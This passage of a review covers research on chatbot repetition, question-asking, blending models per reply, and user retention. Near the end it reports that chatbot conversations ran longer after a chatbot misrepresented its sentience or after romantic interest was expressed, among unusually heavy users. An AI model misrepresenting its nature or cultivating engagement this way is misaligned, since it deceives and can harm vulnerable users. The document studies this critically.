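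The workers tolerated many questions. People asked one in 29% of their turns, but the chatbot got its best enjoyment score when it asked one in 66%. When it asked one in almost every reply, only 12% of workers said it asked too many. Raters in the AFEC study also favoured a system that often asked questions. See and colleagues warn that people may be less patient in real life than in a task that requires them to ask about each other, and a six-turn conversation gives a habit little time to become annoying. Their rule against repeated word pairs also blocked some ordinary questions, since "do you" and "what is" soon count as repeats. A chatbot set to ask a question in every reply did so only 80% of the time until the researchers relaxed the rule.

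More recent studies use language models to judge whole conversations, and these judges may not be very sensitive to repetition. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five chatbots talked with simulated users who became more and more upset, and GPT-4o scored both the single replies and the whole dialogue. The most repetitive chatbot, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on emotional support, had a Self-BLEU across turns of 0.31, compared with 0.14 for the original model. On a scale from 1 to 10, it scored 6.78 for specificity and engagement per reply and 6.73 for the whole dialogue. The two scores were also within 0.06 of each other for the other four chatbots.

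Deng and colleagues argue that long replies get high engagement scores by looking detailed, even when they are repetitive. The evidence is mixed, because the chatbot with the longest replies scored higher than the original Llama 3 but the one with extra training scored lower. Similarly, in *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion in conversation, smaller models sometimes repeated their arguments over six turns, which lowered their scores for quality but not always for persuasive effect.

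### Choosing a model at random for each reply

A developer can also vary a conversation by changing which model writes each reply. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Blending Is All You Need*, tested this on Chai Research's chat platform. At every turn, the program picks one of three models with equal probability. The chosen model reads the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, and answers. The models had 6 billion to 13 billion parameters, and since only one runs per reply, the blend costs no more to run than its average member.

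The researchers randomly assigned new users to the blend, to one of its members or to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and followed them for 30 days. They measured retention, the share of a group that chats on a given day after joining:

retention on day k = users in the group who chat on day k / all users in the group

They also measured engagement, the share of the group active at a given time. To compare systems, they divided each group's figures by those of one member, Pygmalion, and fitted a line to the logarithms of these ratios. With Pygmalion at 0 on this scale, the blend's starting engagement was 1.7, GPT-3.5's was 0.5, and the other two members' were 0.2 and 0.1. The blend also had higher engagement and retention than GPT-3.5 on day 20. One member, Vicuna, lost users more slowly than the blend, but its starting engagement was so much lower that the researchers estimated it would need about a year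 to catch up.

Comparing the blend with its own members is more informative than comparing it with GPT-3.5. Every reply in the blend comes from one of the three models, so if users judged each reply separately, the blend should score between the worst and best of them. It beat all three, which implies that something about the mixture over a whole conversation appealed to users. Lu and colleagues credit more diverse replies, but they did not measure diversity. Alternatively, each model may write better when the conversation contains good replies from the others. A single model with a higher sampling temperature would have been a useful comparison, since it adds variety without mixing models.

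The evidence is also limited because the company tested its own method on its own platform. The researchers report no significance tests or margins of error. They give the group size as 5,000 users in one place and at least 10,000 in another, and date the same results to both day 20 and day 30. The three small models had extra training on conversations and used a reward model to choose their replies, whereas the company could use GPT-3.5 only through OpenAI's interface. The blend may therefore have beaten the much larger GPT-3.5 more because of this preparation than because of blending.

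Models combined in one chatbot may also grow more alike as a conversation continues. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When two copies of one model debated, their replies drifted towards a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Two different models moved towards each other's styles, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. One model in a blended chatbot could similarly come to set the style for the others, though the drift may be weaker because the user keeps bringing in new material.

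### What it means when users come back

Retention measures what people do, so it is harder to bias than a questionnaire, but people return to a program for many reasons. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned one group to talk to a companion chatbot every day and another to play word games. After the study, 14 of 65 people (22%) in the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot, compared with 40 of 65 (62%) in the other group who said they had kept playing the games. This is weak evidence about the quality of the chatbot's conversation, since a short daily puzzle may be easier to keep up.

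Chatbot use also tends to fall over time whatever the developer does. In a seven-week trial of nutrition chatbots, *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) found that messages, conversations and days of use declined in all three groups. A decline in use therefore doesn't prove that users have tired of repetition. Lu and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing versions on one platform over the same period.

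Newer tests on live products use the same design. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes randomly assigning users to the updated chat model or the current one at every update. It separates engagement breadth (whether a user is active at all in each period) from engagement depth (how much active users do). A repetitive chatbot might keep its most devoted users talking while others stop opening it, in which case breadth would fall while depth stayed the same or rose.

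Long conversations are not necessarily good ones either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people who talked to chatbots at great length, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations among unusually heavy users, but they show how a chatbot could gain engagement without giving better or more varied replies.
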